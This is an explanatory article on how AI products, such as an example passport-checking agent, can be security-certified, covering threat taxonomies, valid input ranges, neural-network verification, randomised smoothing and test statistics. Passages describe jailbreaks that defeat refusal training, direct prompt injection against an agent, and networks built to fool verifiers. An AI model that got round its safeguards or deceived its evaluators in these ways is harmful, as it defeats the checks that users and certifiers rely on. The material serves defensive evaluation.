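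Most of this agrees with the NIST taxonomy, but the terms don't always match. CEN and CENELEC extend data poisoning to data that a product retrieves while it is running, whereas Vassilev and colleagues discuss a poisoned retrieval database under indirect prompt injection. If somebody plants a false passport design in the bank's reference files, one developer could call it poisoning and another prompt injection. A buyer comparing two security targets should therefore read the descriptions as well as the labels.

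"Model flaws" doesn't quite fit the list, because a flaw is a weakness that harms nobody until something triggers it. Elsewhere the draft refers more precisely to the exploitation of model flaws. None of the six headings names denial of service, although the draft's definition of a cybersecurity incident includes loss of availability.

Evaluators have already started to build on the asset list. The abstract of a conference talk, ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), proposes a modular protection profile for AI products, in which testers would run conventional penetration tests on the assets in prEN 18282. These tests might catch the thief with the USB stick. They might also catch the forger, if the assets include correct outputs and conventional testers know how to attack them.

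### Accidents and attacks

Suppose the checker accepts a forged passport because glare from a lamp hides a printing defect. The applicant may have stood under the lamp by chance or put it there on purpose, and the checker's records could look the same either way. Is this a security failure?

The answer depends on which document the developer follows. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary. CEN and CENELEC define cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties". Common Criteria is broader because it also counts accidents, computer processes and well-meaning users who make mistakes as sources of threats.

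There is a good argument for treating accidents and attacks separately, because each needs its own error rate, as with the baggage scanner. For example, glare that causes an error for one ordinary applicant in a million could work every time for a forger who knows how to produce it.

Any repeatable mistake that would benefit somebody is a potential attack, so the developer's list of known errors is a sensible place for testers to start. The same safeguard may also work against mistakes and attacks. For example, a second person checking the labels could catch a forgery marked as genuine, whether the employee who labelled it was tired or bribed. Rejecting genuine passports in poor light is a serious nuisance for applicants, but it is probably a problem of accuracy rather than security unless somebody could profit from it.

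Listing only malicious threats is harder to justify when the product is an agent. If the checker mistakenly emails one customer's passport to another, the first customer loses as much confidentiality as if a thief had arranged it. Under Common Criteria, the developer can list this mistake as a threat from a computer process. A developer who copied threats only from the NIST taxonomy would omit it, and the product could pass while making the mistake regularly.

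### Harmful use by an authorised user

Someone with permission to use a product can still damage an asset inside it. A bank clerk, for example, might use the checker's search function to look up a former partner's address. Common Criteria lists a system administrator who violates users' privacy as an example threat, so the standard easily covers the clerk too.

A user who asks a chatbot for a convincing letter to defraud pensioners is harder to classify. The user may have paid for the service, no stored data has leaked, and the model has followed its instructions. Common Criteria is concerned with assets inside the product's environment, and the victims and their savings are outside it.

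Vassilev and colleagues deal with this through their fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker deliberately gets round a technical restriction that the system's owner has placed on its use. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that defeats the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Getting a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter would therefore count as an attack if it meant getting round such a restriction, and as ordinary use if the chatbot had none.

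That makes little sense from the pensioners' point of view, but it suits certification quite well. A laboratory can test whether a stated restriction holds, but not whether anyone will ever use a product to do harm. Common Criteria also has a place for such a restriction, because a security target can contain organisational security policies as well as threats and assumptions. These policies are rules that the product or its environment has to enforce.

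The main objection is that someone has to decide which outputs break the rule. Evaluators may disagree about whether a letter is fraudulent or just pushy, and a buyer could mistake a pass for proof that the product is harmless. The claim might also be hard to meet, since Vassilev and colleagues reported in 2025 that models remained highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection.

The CEN and CENELEC draft leaves some room for argument about whether a paying customer counts as an attacker. A customer is not obviously one of its "unauthorized third parties", but the draft defines direct prompt injection as supplying crafted instructions to make a system behave contrary to its intended use, which a customer can do.

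The developer can avoid much of the difficulty by restricting actions instead of topics. A threat to the document checker might read: "A registered applicant words a message so that the agent sends an email to somebody other than that applicant." An evaluator can check the recipient's address without judging whether the email is harmful.

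## Which inputs and outputs count as valid, and what can be proved about them?

The security target for the document checker now describes an applicant who submits altered passports through the bank's app. The laboratory must also know which photographs the claim covers. Without a limit, "the checker rejects forged passports" includes a forgery photographed in total darkness, which no product could detect. The developer could also excuse any failure afterwards by saying that the claim didn't cover passports held at that angle. Declaring a valid input range, the set of inputs for which the security claim is meant to hold, settles which photographs count before testing starts.

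An attacker can send any input the app or server accepts, including inputs outside the range the claim covers. The security target therefore also has to state what the product does with those inputs.

### Reject, decline or answer

Malformed input includes a text file renamed as a photograph, an image zero pixels wide, or a file whose header declares an absurd size. Ordinary code can recognise these without considering what the picture shows, and should reject them before they reach the model. A developer can also leave these checks to someone else, as MindSpore's developer did through an assumption about input validation.

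Other inputs are well formed but outside the intended conditions, such as a sharp photograph of a driving licence, or a passport from a country that was missing from the training data. The model will still return a score, because it computes a number from any grid of pixels. The product has to detect that the score means little and refer the applicant to the bank's staff instead of deciding.

The security claim must hold on all valid input, including input meant to deceive. A forged passport photographed as the app instructs is valid input, even if the forger has altered it to fool the model. If a developer defined the range of valid input as "unaltered photographs of passports", the word "unaltered" would exclude every evasion attack.

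Unsuitable input is often difficult to tell from valid input. No simple rule recognises a passport, so the product may need a second trained model to recognise one, and an attacker can try to fool that model too. This detector is a security function and should be inside the target of evaluation, with its own error rates. The security target should also limit how often the product declines genuine passports under ordinary conditions. Otherwise a checker that refers everybody to staff would pass, since it never accepts a forgery.

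### Writing down the range

The range has several layers, and they differ in how easily a tester can check them.

| Layer | Possible entry for the document checker | How a tester decides whether a photograph complies |
|---|---|---|
| Format and numeric limits | Colour JPEG, 1,000 to 4,000 pixels on each side, every value from 0 to 255 | Runs a short program |
| Operating conditions | Passport from a listed country, whole page visible, camera within 20 degrees of straight on, indoor lighting | Measures them in the laboratory; has to judge photographs from elsewhere by eye or with another model |
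| Permitted perturbation (a small change to the input) | Any change of up to 8 levels in each pixel value | Compares the photograph with the original |

Researchers usually define the permitted perturbation with a formula. Let x be the original image, written as a list of pixel values and scaled so that 0 is darkest and 1 is brightest. The range then contains every image x′ for which

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

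where i runs over all the pixel values. The left-hand side is the max-norm distance, which is simply the largest change to any single value. A common choice for ε is 8/255, or about 0.03. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11. Every pixel can change at once, so a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels can have more than 10^49,000 permitted versions. No laboratory could test them all, which is why a mathematical proof is attractive.

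This limit is convenient, but it poorly describes the changes a passport forger can make. Glare, a slight rotation or a sticker changes some pixels by far more than 8 levels. The formula also assumes that the right answer is the same for every permitted image. That is reasonable for telling horses from ships, but a forged page might differ from a genuine one only in a faint background pattern, by fewer than 8 levels. A model that ignored all changes of that size couldn't detect the forgery. The developer has to choose ε by looking at how genuine and forged pages differ, not by copying it from a research paper.

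### Valid outputs

The output needs a range too. The basic checker has three allowed classes, "accept", "refer" and "reject", and a score between 0 and 1. The developer can add a confidence limit, so that the product accepts a passport only if the score is above 0.95. A model's score need not match how often it is right, so fewer than 95 per cent of accepted passports may be genuine. "Refer" is a valid output, but because it is a form of refusal, it needs a limit on how often the product may use it.

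The agent version produces more than a class, so its range also needs an output schema and a list of permitted tool calls. The schema is a fixed template for the output, such as a verdict and a reason code from a list of twelve, with no free text. The list of permitted calls names the functions the agent may use and limits what it may pass to them. For example, it might allow emails only to the applicant's registered address.

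Ordinary code can compare every output with these rules and block any that break them, but it cannot determine whether a permitted output is correct. "Accept" is on the list whether the passport is genuine or forged. The set of valid outputs therefore has to depend on the input, and for a forged passport it contains only "refer" and "reject".

### The operational design domain in aviation

Safety engineers have a similar concept, the operational design domain, which means the conditions in which an automated system is supposed to work, such as weather, location and time of day. The term began with self-driving cars. The European Union's aviation safety regulator uses both it and a separate term, "operational domain", in its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (EASA, 2024). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, explains that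 the operational domain describes the whole system and the operational design domain describes its machine-learning part. One of EASA's example applications is a system that guides landings by camera. The aircraft might be allowed to land in light snow, while the model's domain covers only images in which the runway markings are visible. Another part of the system then has to handle landings where snow hides the markings.

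*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular format for these lists because EASA gives no further guidance on defining the domains. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually start from driving scenarios. Starting from data probably suits a security laboratory better, because the laboratory has to decide whether a particular input is in range.

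The guidance is also unfinished. EASA describes its concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. It has since proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA opened a three-month consultation on the proposal in November 2025 and plans a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

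Security evaluators could usefully borrow the separate lists for product and model. The bank's customers apply from home at night with old phones, so if the model's range covers only well-lit photographs, comparing the lists shows the gap. Safety engineers can give less weight to rare conditions because weather occurs by chance, but a forger can create those conditions deliberately, as with the glare from the lamp. The laboratory therefore has to search for failures under rare conditions within the range, as well as sampling typical ones.

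### The formal claim and how to prove it

In mathematical form, the claim is that for every input x in a set X, the model's output f(x) lies in a set Y:

for all x ∈ X, f(x) ∈ Y

Suppose X contains every image within 8/255 of one photograph of a forgery, and Y contains every output in which "forged" scores higher than "genuine". The claim then means that no permitted change to that photograph gets the forgery accepted, a property researchers call local robustness.

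A neural-network verifier takes a network's weights, the valid inputs X and the valid outputs Y, and tries either to prove that every input in X gives an output in Y or to find a counterexample. Most verifiers calculate how far each number inside the network can vary. For example, a toy network might read two pixels, a and b, each between 0.4 and 0.6. It computes a − b and b − a, replaces any negative result with 0, and adds the two. The claim to check is that the total never exceeds 0.3.

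Each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so it lies between 0 and 0.2 after negative values are set to 0. Adding the two upper limits gives 0.4, which is too high to prove the claim. But the two differences can't both be positive, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If a is at least b, the second term is 0, and if b is larger, the first term is 0. The total is at most 0.2 in both cases. These cases cover every input, so the claim is proved.

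Real verifiers use tighter limits than these, but they split the problem into cases when the limits are still too loose. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits could produce more than a billion. This is the main reason verifiers run out of time on large networks.

When the inputs are a few physical quantities, such as the five that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, a developer can describe the set of valid inputs, X, exactly, but nobody can write a formula for "all photographs of forged passports". Verifiers therefore usually prove a claim about the images close to one test image at a time. These proofs don't cover a new forgery that isn't close to any of the test images.

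### Results from the 2026 verification competition

Developers of verifiers compare their programs every year at VNN-COMP. Participating teams and other researchers propose the networks, claims and time limits, and the organisers run all the programs on computers of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report eleven teams and 30 sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

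The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the claim in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. In an evaluation, a counterexample would mean the network had failed. Its results varied widely between sets.

| What the network does | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on turns to avoid a collision | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
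| Classifies malware | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Classifies sentences | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifies small photographs into 100 categories | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifies small photographs with a transformer (the type of network behind language models) | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The overall success rate of 94 per cent is misleadingly high, because nearly a third of the problems come from one set with a tiny sentence classifier. The transformers had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, and the permitted change was one level of pixel intensity. But the winner also proved all 18 claims about an image classifier with 138 million weights, though some of those claims allowed changes to only one pixel.

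Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One set of problems used networks trained to resist small changes to their input images. Its designer measured the networks' ordinary accuracy and their "certified accuracy", the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer.

| Images and permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
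|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 categories), 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 categories), 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

A bank would not buy a checker that was right 57 per cent of the time, however good its proofs were. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, a permitted change fools the network on most of the images that it classified correctly but the verifier couldn't verify, so slow verifiers account for few of the missing proofs.

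A laboratory would also have to trust the verifier. Eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. Mistaken proofs are particularly hard to spot. A program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims about transformers, far more than the winner, and nobody produced a counterexample. But the test set's designers had removed most of the images with known attacks, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Vibecheck came second without a recorded error, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers want every program to eventually supply a proof that others can check.

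Even a correct proof may not apply to the delivered product. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't account for this. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that detect such differences and behave differently depending on the computer running them. These networks fooled every verifier the researchers tested. An honest developer is unlikely to build such a network, but a laboratory can't assume good faith, because the developer supplies the weights and benefits from a pass. The security target should specify the hardware, the software that runs the model and the numerical precision, and the laboratory should at least test the model in that configuration.

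### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the network. The product makes many copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If somebody alters the photograph slightly, the new noisy copies will mostly resemble the old ones, so the share of copies that get each answer can change only slightly.

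Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large the alteration can be before the winner might change. The answer is the same for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and pB is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28.

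Suppose σ is 0.5, and the model classifies 90 per cent of noisy copies as forged and 10 per cent as genuine. The radius R is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. This is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. Within that distance, an attacker could change a single value by 64 per cent of its range, or every value in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels by about 3 levels. In a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, an equal change to every value would have to be less than a tenth of a level. A buyer therefore needs to know the image size to interpret the radius, and can't compare it directly with a max-norm limit such as 8/255.

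Smoothing works with much larger networks than most verifiers can handle. Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, when no other method with a guarantee was feasible there. However, every decision requires many runs of the model, and noise with σ = 0.5 would probably hide the fine printing that reveals a forged passport. The guarantee also applies only to the model with the voting procedure, not to the same weights shipped without it.

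The probabilities pA and pB must be estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that pA is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of about 1.37 when σ is 0.5. A larger radius would require more copies or more noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook* (2022) describes versions that allow larger changes in some directions than in others, but it also describes a line of negative results about the method, so it gives a buyer no reason to treat smoothing as a general solution.

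The radius measures how stable the answer is, and a wrong answer can be stable too. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) rates attacks on smoothed models by the radius within which the model provably keeps giving the attacker's answer. A successful attack could therefore have a large certified radius. The laboratory needs labelled test images to learn how often the stable answers are right.

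### Two meanings of "certified"

In this research, "certified robustness" means a mathematical guarantee calculated for a particular model, input and permitted change. The developer can calculate it without an accredited laboratory checking the result or a certification body issuing a certificate. A third-party certificate, by contrast, may rest entirely on tests and documents, without any mathematical guarantee.

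A developer could submit robustness proofs as evidence for third-party certification. The laboratory could then confirm that the proofs apply to the delivered weights, repeat some of them with a different verifier, and check that the perturbation bound ε is relevant to the stated threat. Where there is no proof, the laboratory has to measure the error rate on a sample of inputs and compare it with a pass mark. A buyer who sees "certified robust" in a brochure should ask who certified the product and for which inputs.

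### Why text is harder, and what can still be bounded

Small changes to pixel values usually leave a picture looking the same, but text has no equally natural measure of a small change. Counting changed characters doesn't work well, because changing one letter turns "now approved" into "not approved", while two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing.

Another approach is to measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text. In the competition's sentence-classification set, the designers generated variations of each sentence, converted each variation into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The verifiers then had to prove that a small classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 cases, but a counterexample is only a point in the box, and there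 may be no sentence that produces it. A proof is also limited, because an attacker's rewording may fall outside the box.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. For embedding changes of up to 0.002, the method verified the model's next token (a word or part of a word) for 54 per cent of samples with one safety margin and 40 per cent with a larger one. The larger margin was needed because the smaller one had allowed false guarantees. It produced none in 150 checks on GPT-2, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a proof that the margin is always sufficient. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards, and the result covers only the next token, while a useful answer contains many.

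Smoothing doesn't transfer directly either, because there is no way to add a little bell-curve noise to a letter. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, instead changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, gives a formula for its chance of success. If α is the chance that the attack fails on one altered copy, and N is the number of copies, then the defence succeeds with probability

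Σ C(N,t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N,t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies and α = 0.8, the defence works 94 per cent of the time. If α is only 0.4, it works 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

The guarantee therefore depends on α, which depends on the attack. The original version assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks. This is more realistic, but an attack written in ordinary persuasive prose would probably still work with a few typing errors, and the estimate can't cover an attack that nobody has seen. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM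 Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes removing random parts of the prompt instead, and points out that any such method must leave the application's fixed template intact. A guarantee of this kind would still measure changes to the text rather than to its meaning.

The strongest claims about a language model product concern the ordinary code around the model. The developer can limit the length of the input, the characters it may contain and the number of actions per request. If every email from the document checker passes through code that accepts only the applicant's registered address, a laboratory may be able to prove that no input can make the agent email anyone else. X then contains every possible text, so nobody has to define a distance between sentences. The proof still holds if the model changes, as long as the agent has no other way to send email. But it covers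 only the recipient, so the agent could still send the applicant another customer's passport number unless the output schema makes that impossible.

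## How does a threat become a requirement that can be tested?

A laboratory can't test a threat directly. For the document checker, the threat is that an applicant alters a forged passport until the checker accepts it. This doesn't specify how often the checker may be fooled or how many forgeries the testers should try. The developer decides these points in stages, each of which has to follow from the one before.

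| Stage | Entry for the document checker |
|---|---|
| Threat | An applicant who sees only verdicts alters a forged passport until the checker accepts it |
| Objective | The checker limits how often such an applicant succeeds |
| Functional requirement | For forged passports within the valid input range, the checker answers "refer" or "reject", except in a stated share of attacks |
| Metric | The share of attacks that end in "accept", where one attack is one forged passport and up to 20 photographs of it |
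| Pass mark | Below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence |
| Test procedure | Testers make 59 forgeries by listed methods and attack with each; a single acceptance fails the product |

The objective only limits the applicant's success, which Common Criteria permits. Under the standard, countering a threat can mean removing it, making an attack less likely to succeed, or making an attack require more expertise or resources. Hardly any learned model could pass if threats had to be removed entirely. The wording must still match from one stage to the next, because the author has to show that meeting the requirements achieves the objective. A requirement that allows some forgeries to be accepted can't achieve an objective of stopping every forgery.

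If the objective is missing, nobody has decided whether the checker or the bank's staff must catch the forgery. If the functional requirement is missing, the laboratory has no grounds to fail the product for accepting a forgery. Common Criteria also forbids functional requirements that trace to no objective, so a developer can't pad the security target with impressive functions that address no threat.

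Without a metric, testers could count by photograph or by attack and get very different results. If each photograph of a forgery had an independent 5 per cent chance of acceptance, an applicant who submitted 20 over four days would have a 64 per cent chance of having at least one accepted. Without a pass mark, the laboratory could report that the checker accepted 4 forgeries out of 59, but not whether that was good enough. Without a test procedure, one laboratory might try crude photocopies and another skilled forgeries, and reach opposite verdicts on the same checker.

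The assurance requirements also have to fit the threat. Common Criteria gives the example of a mismatch in which a security target names very capable attackers but requires little or no vulnerability analysis.

### Completing the standard's templates

The catalogue of functional requirements consists of templates, which Common Criteria calls components. An author turns a template into a requirement through four operations.

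| Operation | What the author does | Example from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Fills in a blank | The product detects when 3 unsuccessful login attempts occur |
| Selection | Picks from a printed list | The product tests itself at start-up, periodically or when an authorised user asks |
| Refinement | Adds detail that makes the requirement stricter | Users must log in with a username and password, where the template left the method open |
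| Iteration | Uses the same template more than once | One requirement covers RSA signatures and another covers AES encryption |

Authors may refine or iterate any template, but they can fill in blanks and pick options only where the template has them. A protection profile may leave a blank open or limit the values allowed in it, so developers of different products can use the same profile. A security target describes one product, so its author must fill in every blank.

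For the checker's login screen, the developer writes "3" in the blank. An evaluator then types three wrong passwords and sees whether the product detects them.

### Why learned behaviour needs extended requirements

The checker's verdicts are harder to fit into the catalogue. The catalogue has a component called "unforgeable authentication", part of which concerns preventing the use of copied authentication data. To adapt it to passports, the developer would have to add "in at least 95 per cent of attacks", because the component has no blank for an error rate. Common Criteria counts a change as a refinement only if any product that meets the new requirement also meets the original. This change would let through attacks that the original forbids, so Common Criteria treats the result as an extended requirement.

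An extended requirement is based on a new template that the author writes. Common Criteria allows extended requirements where the catalogue has nothing suitable or would be very difficult to use. The new template must be "clear, unambiguous and evaluable", meaning that an evaluator can show systematically whether a product meets it. "The checker shall be robust against forged passports" doesn't qualify, because two evaluators could disagree about what counts as robust.

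The author also lists any other requirements that the new one depends on. For the checker, a sensible dependency would be a requirement that only administrators can change the score needed for acceptance. If any bank employee could lower it from 0.95 to 0.5, the error rate the laboratory measured would no longer apply.

Once the author has defined the template, evaluators treat requirements based on it like any others. The security target must carry the label "CC Part 2 extended" to show that it goes beyond the catalogue. A buyer who sees this label should read the new template closely, because the developer may have written it, as MindSpore's developer did.

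### What a robustness requirement has to fix

Another laboratory can reproduce a robustness verdict only if the requirement and its test procedure settle seven things.

| Item | Possible entry for the document checker | What a developer could do if it were left open |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Forged and genuine passports that the laboratory obtains and the developer has never seen | Supply images that the model saw in training |
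| Attack class and budget | Reprinted or altered pages; 20 photographs and two days' work per forgery | Argue that a successful attack took too much effort to count |
| Attacker's knowledge | The verdict only, without scores, weights or code | Give testers less information than a real forger has |
| Metric | The share of forgeries that the checker accepts at least once | Report the share of photographs, which is usually lower |
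| Threshold (the pass mark) | Below 5 per cent | Choose a limit after seeing the result |
| Confidence level | 95 per cent | Present ten clean attacks as an error rate of zero |
| Minimum accuracy without attack | The checker accepts at least 90 per cent of genuine passports | Pass by refusing nearly everybody |

For an attack on image files, the budget would include the perturbation limit ε and the number of queries.

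The laboratory has to measure accuracy and resistance to attack with the same settings. The *Biometric Mechanisms Protection Profile* (2021), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), warns that one error rate of a biometric product can easily be tuned close to zero if the opposite one is allowed to rise. The document checker's developer could do the same by raising the score needed for acceptance during the attack test and lowering it for the test with genuine passports.

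### How many attacks the laboratory has to try

Suppose a share p of all attacks succeed against the checker. A single attack then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attacks are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A clean result is convincing only if a bad product would seldom achieve one. For 95 per cent confidence, a checker whose failure rate is exactly at the limit should have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

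(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 5 per cent, p is 0.05 and the division is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the laboratory needs 59 attacks. For a limit of 1 per cent, the division is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so it needs 299.

The 95 per cent describes the test, not the probability that the checker is good enough. A checker that fails against 5 per cent or more of attacks would have less than a one in 20 chance of getting through 59 attacks without a failure. By the same formula, ten attacks without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26 per cent.

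The laboratory can also allow a few failures if it runs more attacks.

| Failures allowed | Attacks needed for a rate below 5% | Attacks needed for a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest attacks, but it often rejects good products. A checker with a true failure rate of 1 per cent is well inside the 5 per cent limit, yet it would fail the 59-attack test 45 per cent of the time and the 124-attack test only 13 per cent of the time. A developer who expects to be near the limit might reasonably pay for the longer test.

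The laboratory has to set the number of attacks and permitted failures before it starts. If it could repeat the 59-attack test with fresh forgeries until a run had no failures, a checker with a failure rate of 5 per cent would have a 39 per cent chance of passing within ten tries.

All these figures hold only if the attacks are independent. Fifty-nine photographs of one forged page are closer to one trial than to 59, because whatever gets one accepted will probably work for the others. Forgeries made on the same printer or by the same tester may also share weaknesses. The laboratory should therefore vary the printers, testers and passport designs, and count all photographs of the same forgery as one trial.

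The figures also hold only if later attacks come from the same mix as the tests and the checker does not change. Random sampling can roughly reproduce the mix of ordinary applicants, but forgers keep the methods that work and drop the others. A clean run of 59 tests therefore supports a limit of 5 per cent only for forgeries made by the listed methods in similar proportions. Attackers who adapt to the product require a different kind of test.

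### How biometric products dealt with error rates

Products that recognise people by their faces or fingerprints also have an error rate, and attackers try to fool them with fakes. Certifiers of these products have tried several kinds of requirement.

BSI's 2010 *Fingerprint Spoof Detection Protection Profile* covers systems that distinguish real fingers from fake ones. The catalogue had nothing on spoofing or biometrics, so BSI defined an extended requirement that the product "shall be able to detect" whether a fingerprint is spoofed or genuine. Instead of setting an error limit, the profile refers to a "toolbox", a list of fakes that the product must be able to recognise.

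The list gives every laboratory the same starting point. But BSI deliberately left out vulnerability analysis, so the evaluation does not cover attackers who invent a new kind of fake. BSI recommends the profile only for uses where assurance about a product's basic function is enough. TÜV Informationstechnik (2010), a German testing company, described a second profile that adds its own form of vulnerability analysis. Even under the first profile, the developer needs a process for handling new fakes.

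ISO's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (ISO/IEC 19989, 2020) later supplied shared extended templates and additional instructions for evaluators. BSI used these templates in its 2021 profile. One template requires the product to keep two error rates within limits and leaves a blank for each limit. The false accept rate is how often the product mistakes one person for another, and the false reject rate is how often it rejects the right person.

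The template for detecting fakes, however, still has no error limit. BSI chose not to follow the full metrics-based approach to testing with fakes because it considered metrics unsuitable for this kind of security certification. There is a good argument for that position, since a product can detect most fakes on average and still be defeated by an attacker who finds one recipe that works and uses it every time. But without a limit, evaluators have to decide for themselves how many missed fakes are too many, unless a single one is enough to fail the product.

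The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes secure login, runs a certification programme that sets limits for fakes. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) defines four levels for the biometric components of login devices.

| | Level 1 | Level 1+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test subjects for false accepts and rejects | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| False accept limit | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
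| False reject limit | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Test subjects for fakes | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Types of fake | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Limit on accepted fakes, for each type | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

One clause of the document assigns the 0.01 per cent limit to Levels 2 and 2+ instead, but the rules on test size support the version in the table.

The false accept rate comes from comparing ordinary people with one another. FIDO Alliance points out that it does not measure how the product handles a dedicated attack, so the programme tests fakes separately. For each type of fake, the laboratory makes one copy of the relevant feature of each of the 15 people and presents it ten times. Two gelatine recipes for a false finger can count as separate types. There are 150 presentations per type and 2,100 across all 14 types. For each type, the product may accept at most 10 of the 150 under the 7 per cent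 limit, or 22 under the 15 per cent limit.

Setting a limit for each type of fake partly answers the objection to averages. If one type always succeeded and the other 13 never did, the average success rate would be only 7.1 per cent, but the product would still fail. However, a product can't fail on a type that the laboratory doesn't try, and the programme concentrates on attacks that need minimal expertise. Four of the 14 types have to be tailored to the product's technology, which makes the test somewhat harder to prepare for.

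The statistics for fakes are weak. The FIDO Alliance compares the observed acceptance rate with the limit and makes no allowance for chance. The laboratory presents each fake ten times, so the 150 presentations aren't independent. Even if they were, 10 acceptances would show only that the true rate is below about 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

False accepts and rejects get more careful treatment, but at 80 per cent confidence. This changes 0.05 to 0.20 in the formula above, so 161 clean trials, instead of 299, are enough to support a rate below 1 per cent. A product with a rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass about one time in five.

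If 25 test subjects each make ten attempts and no errors occur, the FIDO Alliance counts 25 trials, not 250, which supports a false reject rate below 6.4 per cent. This precaution is sensible because one person's attempts resemble each other. For false accepts, it counts all 300 possible pairs of the 25 people and concludes that the rate is below 0.54 per cent. This is harder to defend, because one person whose face is easily mistaken for others affects 24 of the pairs.

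If errors occur, the laboratory uses bootstrapping. A computer draws people at random from the test group, allowing repeats, then draws from their attempts and comparisons and recalculates the error rate. It does this at least 1,000 times. The product passes if at least 80 per cent of the recalculated rates fall below the limit. Because the computer draws people as well as their attempts, the results reflect how much the error rate depends on who took part.

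The programme also sets quotas for age, gender and skin tone so that its test subjects resemble the product's users. But the subjects must be experienced with the product and motivated to succeed, so the measured false reject rate may be lower than beginners would experience.

### Who should set the pass mark

FIDO Alliance lets the developer set the product's score limit, which decides how close a match has to be, but the limit must stay the same through all the tests. The programme sets the pass marks. Under the Common Criteria, whoever writes the security target can choose the pass marks too, unless a protection profile has already fixed them.

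Letting the developer choose the maximum failure rate means the requirement can suit the product's use. A bank whose staff look at every accepted passport might tolerate a checker that lets through 10 per cent of forgeries, while a bank that opens accounts automatically might need less than 1 per cent. But the developer usually knows how the product performs before the evaluation starts. If its own tests show a failure rate of 18 per cent, it can claim "below 25 per cent" and will probably pass. The certificate would be accurate, but a buyer who looked only for the word "certified" would not know how many forgeries the product might let through.

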